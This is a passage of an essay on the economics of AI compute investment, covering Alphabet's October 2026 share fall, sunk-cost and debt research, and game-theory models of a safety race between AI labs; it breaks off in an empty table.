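Alphabet published its third-quarter results after the market closed on 28 October 2026. The next day its shares fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since they began trading, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Researchers used event studies to judge the 3G auctions, and the same method gives a rough estimate here. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.3 percent that day, so if Alphabet's shares normally move in line with it, their abnormal return was about −12.3 percent. The true figure was probably a little worse, because Alphabet is a big part of the index and its own fall pulled the index down, while four out of five shares in it rose.

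That fall wiped out about $500 billion. It is tempting to read it as a verdict on AI spending, but the size of the loss argues against that. If investors had decided overnight that every dollar of Alphabet's 2026 capex was wasted, the loss would have been about $200 billion. The company had also merely confirmed its 2026 spending plan. Something else had to be in the news, and a lot was:

| Company | Share price | Cloud growth | Other news in the results |
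|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −12.6% by the next day's close | 103% | Search revenue up 12%, against 15% expected; $8.7 billion paper loss on its stakes in other companies; free cash flow of −$9.1 billion |
| Amazon | About −7% after hours | 39% | Profit and revenue below expectations; weak advertising sales; low profit forecast for the holiday quarter |
| Microsoft | About +4% after hours | 48% | Profit and revenue above expectations; capex below analysts' forecasts |

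Alphabet had the fastest-growing cloud business but by far the worst day. Investors seem to have cared more about its search engine, which still brings in twice as much money as the cloud. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Gerut, said that Google Cloud had done its job and "the problem is everything else". Luke Lango, an analyst, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for data centres with shareholders' money, which he called a "how do we pay for it" problem.

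Microsoft spent less than analysts expected and its shares rose, which fits the idea that investors have tired of capital spending. But Microsoft also beat analysts' profit forecasts, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of spending from that of profit. The figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from after-hours trading, which can mislead. Alphabet's shares were down just over 10 percent at one point that evening and fell further overnight.

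The 8 October report about OpenAI's revenue is a cleaner event because it was a single piece of news about demand. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent, Oracle's 6 percent, Broadcom's 5 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. OpenAI itself had not changed, only the definition of revenue that investors were using. The order of the falls still makes sense, because Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI and CoreWeave is a fragile borrower, whereas Nvidia has usually been paid by the time a data centre opens. The reaction therefore shows which companies investors think would suffer if the labs' sales disappointed, but it is weak evidence about whether those sales will disappoint.

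### What executives say they believe

Bid shading means bidding below one's own estimate in case the estimate is too high. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has described doing this with compute. He says that "a part of my brain wonders if it's going to keep growing 10x", but that he cannot order compute on that basis, because if growth came a year late, or were fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

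In an earlier interview, he had given the rule that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in a "10th percentile" scenario, one so bad that things would turn out better nine times in ten, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. Because a lab can also pay from savings, the rule allows larger orders than it seems to. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it owes on its commitments over the following year. The rule is harder to reconcile with $895.4 billion of commitments stretching into the 2030s, most of which Anthropic can meet only if it keeps growing.

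Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the best-known case for the opposite view in July 2024, when he told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere, because the equipment lasts and many of the company's products need it. The argument is sensible for a company that owns a search engine and a video site, and it does not depend on what rivals do.

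In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived. He was describing a prize that goes to whoever is ready, much like an all-pay auction, in which a cautious bidder loses.

Statements like these are easy to make, and each suits the speaker's company. Amodei's caution makes Anthropic look prudent next to OpenAI. OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30 gigawatts of computing when Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Pichai and Zuckerberg were defending budgets that worried their shareholders.

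None of the three companies' leaders follows quite the reasoning that auction theory recommends. A bidder who understands the winner's curse asks why everyone else was willing to pay less, and lowers its estimate. Amodei holds back because he fears bankruptcy. When he sees rivals ordering more, he concludes that some are "YOLOing", slang for gambling everything, and does not consider that they may have seen stronger demand. He may well be right, but companies that all treat one another's orders as uninformative resemble Eyster and Rabin's cursed bidders.

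### An order that turns out twice too big

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion this year and expects to earn $100 billion next year. It has to order next year's compute now, so it commits to spending the full $100 billion. Its revenue then reaches only $50 billion. Even before paying its staff, it can cover only half the bill, and half its machines sit idle.

The buyer's loss depends on whether it can rent out the spare half of its computing, and at what price. It would recover the full $50 billion it spent on that half by renting it out at full price, but would lose $25 billion if it could only get half price.

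Amodei's example is deliberately extreme, because no lab plans to spend every dollar of its revenue on compute. At about Anthropic's recent ratio, the lab would have ordered $60 billion of compute for the same $100 billion of expected revenue. It is then only $10 billion short, and its spare machines cost it $30 billion. The table gives the lab's result before staff and other costs:

| Price it gets for spare capacity | $100 billion order | $60 billion order |
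|---|---|---|
| What it paid | 0 | +$20 billion |
| Half of what it paid | −$25 billion | +$5 billion |
| A fifth of what it paid | −$40 billion | −$4 billion |
| Nothing | −$50 billion | −$10 billion |

With the smaller order, the lab breaks even if it recovers a third of what the spare machines cost. So the same forecasting error ruins one lab and inconveniences the other because their profit margins differ.

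Whether the second lab should have ordered less depends on whether it could rent out surplus compute. Suppose it considers fivefold and tenfold growth equally likely. If it orders $30 billion of compute, enough for fivefold growth, it makes $20 billion either way. If it orders $60 billion and cannot rent out any surplus, it makes $40 billion or loses $10 billion, an average of $15 billion, so the smaller order is better. If it can rent out the surplus at half price, the larger order makes $40 billion or $5 billion, an average of $22.5 billion, which is better than the smaller order.

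Ordering a lot of compute is therefore a reasonable bet as long as someone will take the surplus. As with the racks that Broadcom guarantees, finding a taker is easier if the lab has lost its customers to a rival than if demand has fallen everywhere. Each lab's order can look sound if the lab assumes that the others will be short of compute, but they cannot all be right when demand disappoints.

The example leaves out the customers a lab would lose for good if it could not serve them. Counting them would make a large order more attractive. The example also leaves out how much cash the lab has. An order with an average profit of $22.5 billion can still be too risky for a lab that could not survive the bad outcome.

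### The best case for each reading

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, compares the industry to airlines to argue that buyers are overpaying. In Ma's *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (2026), he argues that the companies are building more or less the same product, so none can charge much more than the others. They face price wars and high costs and, like airlines, depend on outside suppliers for equipment. Most chips lose value as better ones come out, and more efficient models may need fewer of them, which weakens the comparison with railways made by people who expect the data centres to stay useful.

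Some of what has happened since Marcus wrote in June supports him. Anthropic's customers were quick to spend elsewhere when rivals' models improved, and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was a modest 11 percent. Microsoft was also looking at cheaper open models as alternatives to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Google Cloud's operating margin counts against the airline comparison, because it widened to 36.2 percent in the third quarter, whereas a price war should have narrowed it. Alphabet has not yet recorded most of the cost of the machines it bought in 2026 as an expense, so the 2028 margin will be better evidence. If that margin is still above 30 percent, Marcus is wrong about the cloud companies, though he could still be right about the labs.

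The argument that the race is rational is strongest for the labs. They use most of their compute to develop their next models, and Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a good model takes customers from other labs as well as attracting new ones. If one lab cut its research budget while the others did not, it would save money for a while and then lose its business, so all of them keep spending even if none has misjudged demand.

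In a race of this kind, compute should take a growing share of the labs' combined revenue, because much of the spending only cancels out what rivals spend. Compute rose from 48 to 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, which is consistent with a race, but preparing for a busy winter would produce the same rise. If the share fell for several quarters across all the big labs, that would be evidence against a race. The race explanation already fits the cloud companies less well, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all growing at once and so cannot mainly be taking customers from each other.

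People who think the investment is sound can point to customers who pay extra for capacity and sign ten-year contracts for it. Critics can object that the labs pay with investors' money, so demand would vanish if the investors pulled out. Anthropic's accounts weaken that objection, because its customers have in effect been paying for its compute. It has raised $141 billion and still has about $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. OpenAI has promised to spend more on compute and has yet to publish accounts as detailed.

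A drop in the price of short-term compute below that of long contracts would count against this reading. Short-term compute currently costs more. If it became cheaper, the shortage would be over, and everyone who had recently signed for ten years would have paid too much. An early sign could come from the first of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which either side can give notice to end from January 2027. It would suggest the shortage was easing if Anthropic ended the agreement because it had enough machines, but not if SpaceX ended it because another buyer would pay more.

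## How sunk costs and debt change company decisions

A lab that has overpaid for computing still has to decide whether to finish each of its models. Suppose it has spent $2 billion training one when tests reveal a fault that will put off many customers. Finishing the model would cost another $500 million, and the lab expects to earn only $400 million from it. Finishing would raise the lab's total loss from $2 billion to $2.1 billion, so it should stop. The same would be true if it had already spent $20 billion, or nothing.

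Companies often carry on anyway, and they can have quite different reasons. The managers may feel that stopping would waste the $2 billion. This is the sunk-cost effect, and it is a mistake. They may know that stopping is right but not want to admit that they backed a bad project, which makes sense for their careers and harms the shareholders. The company may have loan repayments or compute commitments to meet, and need whatever cash the project can bring in soonest. Or the money may have bought machines that make the next step cheap. Binmore and Klemperer's thought experiment about refunding the licence fees helps to tell these reasons apart:

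| Why the company carries on | Is it a mistake? | Would it carry on after a full refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers hate to waste what they have spent | Yes | No |
| Managers would have to admit a bad decision | Not for the managers | Probably not |
| Loans or compute commitments fall due | No | Not if the refund covers the payments |
| The machines it bought make the next step cheap | No | Yes |

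### Theatre tickets and radar-proof planes

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the sunk-cost effect with real purchases. They had a university theatre in Ohio randomly charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. All the buyers could see the same ten plays, so the price should not have affected how often they went. But over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average, while each discount group used 3.3.

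The evidence for this result is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference had faded by the second half of the season. Even in the first half, it was statistically significant only under the one-sided test that Arkes and Blumer used, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test. A $2 discount also had as much effect as a $7 one, which is odd if people were responding to how much they had spent.

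Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent 90 percent of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect, when a rival brought out a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining $1 million. When the company had spent nothing and was considering putting $1 million into the same idea, only 10 of 60 students would have invested.

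Part of that gap may be good sense, because the first group would get a $10 million plane for $1 million more. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether the low price had put the others off, so they asked about a new $10 million project instead, and again only 10 out of 60 agreed. But those students would have had to spend the full $10 million. Nobody without a sunk cost was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million, so the experiment can't separate the effect of past spending from the low cost of finishing.

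In another version, students who had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those who had not. If executives react the same way, those who have paid for a training run may be slightly too ready to believe that the model is good, and perhaps safe.

### Standing by a bad choice

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic study of escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing project because they chose it. About 240 business students played an executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two product divisions. They then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after learning that somebody else had made the first. Staw found that students gave more to a failing division if they had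 picked it themselves.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and got a different result (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, it did not ask participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, as Staw had. That step could matter a great deal if people escalate mainly because they have committed themselves to defending their choice.

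Other attempts have also had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Białek and his colleagues list earlier studies, including one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in marketing decisions, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*. They attribute some of the confusion about the effect to a failure to separate two kinds of decision: whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and whether to put more money into an unfinished project, such as a plane. An AI company faces both, since it decides how hard to run the chips it owns and whether to finish a model.

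### Experiments with real stakes

Most of the strong evidence for the sunk-cost effect comes from asking people to imagine losing money. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave people a project with real stakes that they could continue or abandon after a first investment. The more people had already invested, the less likely they were to continue. The researchers attribute this to people becoming more afraid of losses after they have just lost money. When they asked about hypothetical projects, however, they found the usual sunk-cost effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias*, reports that even people who showed the bias in the hypothetical cases did the reverse with real money.

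Some people stick with a bad option after working to get it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from a general tendency to overvalue what one owns, which would have appeared even if the ticket had been free.

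The clearest losses occurred in a market that resembles Shubik's dollar auction. In online penny auctions, bidders pay a fee for every bid and get nothing unless everyone else stops. Rational bidders would bid only as much as the prize justified, leaving the seller no profit on average. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) examined 166,000 of these auctions and found average profit margins above 50 percent. Bidding patterns fitted a model in which people become less willing to quit as their fees mount. Players learned to correct the mistake, but slowly.

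The sunk-cost effect appears in some settings and is absent or reversed in others, and we can't tell from laboratory results which to expect from a chief executive. Evidence from companies is harder to collect, because a company that pays more for something usually also believes in it more. Managers who keep an expensive business going may be refusing to admit a loss, or they may still have good reasons to think it will succeed. Guenzel (2025) found a way around this problem in *In Too Deep*.

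### Acquisitions whose price changed by chance

When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares rather than their value. Suppose a company agrees to pay 10 million shares worth $10 each. The purchase will cost $110 million if a rising stock market takes the shares to $11, and $90 million if a falling one takes them to $9. In Guenzel's sample, an average of 105 days passed between signing and completion. The managers had committed themselves at signing, so a later rise in the cost did not mean that they thought more highly of the business they were buying.

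Guenzel compared 279 American acquisitions that the buyers later sold off with similar ones that they kept. He measured only the changes in cost that came from movements in the whole market. The cost difference between deals at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these changes was only slightly more than 1 percent of the buyer's stock-market value, but buyers were 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the costlier business in any given year.

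A rising stock market might also have made the businesses more worth keeping. To check this, Guenzel looked at deals that fixed the price in dollars, so that the buyer handed over fewer shares if their price rose. Market movements before these deals closed did not predict whether the buyer later sold the business, and neither did movements after the other deals closed. The market seemed to affect the decision to sell only when it changed what the buyer paid.

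Among the businesses that buyers eventually sold, the same increase in cost cut the rate of sale by 13 percent while the chief executive who had made the purchase was in charge, and by 7 percent under a successor. A successor neither made the original investment nor has a mistake to admit, so this result alone doesn't separate the sunk-cost effect from the protection of reputations. But the effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, which suggests that career concerns were not the main reason. It was strongest at the smallest buyers, at about 16 percent, and weakest at the largest, at about 8 percent. Guenzel thinks the managers of larger firms are more sophisticated and so less prone to the error.

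Reputations may matter more elsewhere. Guenzel mentions a study in which mutual fund managers were quicker to sell losing investments inherited from a predecessor. Basketball teams also stick with players they picked early in the draft. Another possible explanation for both is that people usually think highly of what they choose and change their minds slowly.

The acquisitions are the best evidence available that past costs sway large companies, but they are only indirect evidence about AI. Selling a subsidiary is a different decision from delaying a model, and the estimated delays were short, with a median of 38 days. The effect could be stronger in AI, though, because executives there chose to buy their computing and argued for it in public, while the managers Guenzel studied could not be blamed for the cost changes. Most of the AI executives are also still in charge, and the effect in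 acquisitions was strongest while the original managers remained.

### When the next step really is cheap

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get many power plants under construction before protesters noticed. He reasoned that once the concrete was in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer treat this as an appeal to sunk costs, but he could have been right even if no one was swayed by the money already spent. A half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so it may be worth finishing even if it should never have been started.

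Chips work the same way. Suppose a training run would use up $800 million worth of chip life, plus $200 million of electricity and staff time, and would bring in $500 million. A lab without the chips should not buy them for this run. A lab that already owns them and has no other use for them should go ahead, because it would spend $200 million and bring in $500 million.

The decision also depends on how much rent the lab could get for the machines. If it could rent them out for $400 million over the same period, the run would cost $600 million, including the forgone rent, and the lab should rent them out instead. So owning the chips does not make training cheap in a shortage, and a lab that pauses can recover much of the cost if its contracts let it sublet. In a glut, the rent might fall to $100 million, and the run would go ahead. Overbuilding therefore gives owners of AI computing a sound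 reason to train more models, even if they ignore what they paid.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

Debt can change decisions because owners and lenders do not share gains and losses equally. Suppose a lab must repay $80 billion next year. If it delays a model to fix a safety problem, the company will be worth $100 billion. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that all goes well and the company is worth $160 billion, and an even chance of an accident that leaves it worth $20 billion. These are the average results, in billions of dollars:

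| | Delay | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 20 | 40 |
| Lenders | 80 | 50 |
| Whole company | 100 | 90 |

A lab with no debts would delay, because its owners would bear the whole loss from an accident. The indebted lab's owners do better by releasing the model. They get $80 billion if it goes well, and if it goes badly they lose only the $20 billion they would have had by delaying. Economists call this risk-shifting, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in 1976. In this example, the owners prefer to delay if the lab owes less than $40 billion.

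Lenders know about this temptation, so they charge more or attach conditions to the loan. Zheng's poor bidders could gamble because their credit was cheap. The table omits harm to people outside the company, which even owners with no debts would ignore unless the law or their own scruples stopped them.

### Refusing a good investment

Debt can also make a company too cautious. Suppose an AI lab owes $80 billion but will be worth only $60 billion when the debt is due. It could build a safety system that costs $10 billion and would certainly add $15 billion to its value. A lab without debt would build it and gain $5 billion. The indebted lab has no spare cash, so its owners would have to put in the $10 billion. The lab would then be worth $75 billion, all of which would go to the lenders. The owners would lose their $10 billion, so they refuse. Stewart Myers described this problem, called debt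 overhang, in 1977.

The same owners would still agree to a reckless release. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of making the lab worth $100 billion and otherwise leaves it worth $40 billion. The lab would be worth $55 billion on average, so the release destroys $5 billion of expected value. But the owners would otherwise get nothing, and the release gives them a one-in-four chance of $20 billion.

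Debt overhang and risk-shifting push in opposite directions because they put different people's money at stake. The owners of a troubled company won't put in new money that would mostly benefit the lenders, but will gladly take risks with money that would otherwise go to the lenders. For an AI lab, debt overhang could shrink both the next training run and the safety budget, since both need new money, while risk-shifting would push the lab to rush out models it had already trained. Heavy debt could therefore slow the race to train bigger models and still make each release less careful.

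Both problems are severe only when a company is close to default. After 2000, the big phone companies mostly responded to their debts by selling assets and delaying new networks. They had profitable businesses to protect, so a desperate gamble would have cost their owners a lot.

### Can debt make managers more careful?

Jensen argued in 1986 that debt could be good for a company whose managers have more cash than good projects to spend it on. Such managers tend to spend the extra cash on making the company bigger. If the company has to pay that cash to lenders instead, its managers have to persuade outsiders to finance the next project. One of his examples was the American oil industry, which had kept spending heavily on exploration even though the returns were poor.

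Guenzel's results fit this view. The increase in cost reduced the rate of sale by about 13 percent at companies that could easily raise money, but by only 6 percent at those that could not. Companies short of money had to sell unprofitable businesses, whatever their managers felt about them. For AI, this suggests that the hyperscalers were freest to persist in a mistake while their own cash covered all their spending. Now that they sell so many bonds, they have to convince more outsiders that the spending makes sense.

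Lenders want their money back, though, and may not care how the company saves it. Loans often come with limits like the one on France Telecom's debt, and breaking one gives lenders the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that more workers were injured or fell ill after companies broke these limits, and attributes this to pressure from lenders to cut costs. So lenders may stop a company from wasting money on a bad project but also make its good projects more dangerous for workers.

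### Profits, debt and accidents in other industries

Nobody has enough data to test whether financial pressure makes AI labs less careful, but economists have studied the question in industries with long accident records. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The less profitable airlines had more accidents and minor incidents, and the link was stronger among the smaller airlines. Airlines with low profits may spend less on safety, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

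Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent that profits were above or below target, the chance of an accident fell by 7 percent. One explanation is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by trimming training or maintenance a little, while an airline far from its target has nothing to gain from that. Caskey and Ozel found something similar in 2017 among ordinary employers, whose injury rates were higher when they had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts.

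If the same is true of AI, the risky time for a lab would be just before it publishes financial results or sells shares, when shortening safety tests by a few weeks could decide whether it meets a forecast. A lab in deep financial trouble might have less reason to cut corners than Rose's results suggest, unless it is so close to bankruptcy that its owners start gambling on a recovery.

Evidence on debt is more consistent. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failing to repay it, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more serious recalls. To rule out bad management as the cause, Kini and his colleagues used two events that cut cash flow across whole industries and that no single company had caused.

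Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose when companies took on more debt or suddenly lost cash, and fell when they had a windfall. The effect of windfalls suggests that some companies wanted to spend more on safety but lacked the money. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies short of cash end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Debt payments are due on dates set by contract, unlike spending to prevent future injuries.

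Injuries also substantially reduced the companies' value. So a shortage of cash can lead a company to risk an accident even when the accident would cost it a lot. An AI company may have less to lose, since more of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its staff.

However, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in 2017 that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though these buyers usually load a company with debt. They attribute this to the companies leaving the stock market and no longer having to please investors every quarter. Pressure to meet short-term targets may therefore do as much harm as debt. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which would expose it to that kind of pressure.

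### How far this carries over to AI companies

These studies measure how often ordinary accidents happen across many companies. They provide little evidence about how likely a lab is to cause a rare disaster, because no lab has a long record of disasters to compare. The direction of the effect probably applies to labs better than its size does, and it applies best to decisions that few people notice. A factory manager can quietly put off replacing a worn machine, and a lab can quietly give its safety researchers less computing time or fewer weeks to test a model. The chief executive decides whether to delay a major release, and many people watch that decision, so it is more like the acquisitions Guenzel studied than like skipped maintenance.

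Most of the companies with the most worrying debts, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, do not decide when a frontier model is safe to release. Their lenders can affect a lab only indirectly, for example if its suppliers insist on full payment during a pause. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying its suppliers during a pause of a few months. A lab with less cash, or one whose customers left for a rival during the pause, would be in much the same position as a struggling airline.

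## Models and experiments on slowing an AI race

A lab that delays a model to make it safer has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. The best-known early model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

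If the teams know one another's skill, the leader's care equals its lead in skill divided by the teams' enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, its care is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it were more careful, the runner-up could cut corners, win and be better off. With enmity of 0.5, the leader's care rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger rises with more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more knowledge about rivals.

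The teams choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival doing so. The 2026 models follow decisions over time, and some let companies respond to each other.

### Three labs and one danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore finishes in 22 months instead of 18.

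Half of the industry's value is a commercial prize, and the labs share the other half equally. Finishing early brings a lab profits sooner and improves its chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize instead of one in three.

Speed also adds danger. Each month with a powerful model carries some risk of catastrophe, and so does each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both risks, and its benefits accumulate. A year of research cuts all later risk to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A slower lab spends longer at each dangerous level but knows more about safety when it gets there. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the profits of all three.

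Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. Let V be the amount by which H falls if every lab takes one more month. Labs that decide together should take the month if V is greater than the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.0025, because a delay that everyone shares costs them only the wait. A lab that decides alone slows down only if

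V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. The discount rate counts N times because an accident at one lab destroys every lab's profits, while the lab considers only its own. The rest of the formula is the pull of the prize. With three labs, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the threshold is 0.0825, or 33 times as high as when the labs decide together.

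| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of three holds back | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 69 months for that lab, 20 for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
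| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that holds back alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule brings. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because they have one less competitor to beat, but they still race. Forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by moving more compute from customers into capability research.

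### Assumptions behind the 69 months

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that labs in the model would do that. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain racing that fast, but it cannot show that labs race because of the prize.

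A common rule would still be much slower under a milder assumption about danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule cuts it to about 4 percent. But if the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, or if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent share. If labs learn nothing from safety research, delay only lengthens the exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone.

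Gan says that removing the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if that step comes first. If each lab first has to count all the harm from its own speed, the prize explains only 39 percent of the gap.

The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years. By the end, the labs would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, and 0.06 percent of it would exceed their entire original stock. Lenders seem unlikely to finance eleven doublings in an industry that had almost stopped improving its product. The version with a 12-month limit on delay needs only five doublings, so its more modest result is more useful.

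### Rivals that can respond

A common rule needs someone to enforce it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without an enforced rule. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time and can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

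Suppose racing at full speed raises a company's own profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 percent, while safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow at 20 percent a year, but they run a constant risk of losing everything. If both go only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow at 10 percent a year without that risk.

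- When the risk is below 10 percent a year, both do better by racing, and an agreement to keep level with safety would fall apart.
- Between 10 and 20 percent, either outcome can last. Each company holds back if the other does and races if the other races.
- Above 20 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable. A company in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because nobody is ahead of safety until the rival catches up.

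In the middle range, both companies would prefer restraint, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do. It also depends on how soon each can see what the other is doing, because a company can build a lead with models it has not yet released. If future profits are discounted at 25 percent a year and the risk is 11 percent, restraint lasts only if new models become visible within about eight months. At a risk of 15 percent, restraint can last even if new models stay hidden for about four years. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can't start again. They show that if rivals learn about each other too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

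Information about rivals therefore reduces the danger here, although it increased the danger in the 2016 model. A team in that model chooses only once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to cut its own care to the minimum needed to win. Companies that keep watching each other can punish a rival that speeds up by racing too, and this threat helps to keep both slow. AI labs are closer to these companies, but only if they can see what is happening inside one another. An outside evaluator working within each lab could shorten the time it takes to notice that a rival has sped up.

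In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more companies join the race, each puts more into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

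Entering a race to build AGI can make sense even when the winner can expect a loss. Suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster in which every company loses 200, whether it raced or not. On average, the winner loses 20 (60 − 80). A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI with the same risk expects to lose 80. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50. As Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

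The models differ on whether one company can get its rivals to slow down by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company can credibly commit to moving more carefully. In Gan's model, rivals ignore a small pullback and respond partly to a large one. If the prize were less valuable compared with their other profits, they would speed up after a small pullback. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as closer to Gan's view, since the company wants the whole industry to slow down and won't do it alone.

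### People and language models in the race

In *Racing to Ruin* and the other models, companies calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested real people in a simple race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them up and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

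A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race had nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. In a nine-round race, a player would earn the following on average:

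| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
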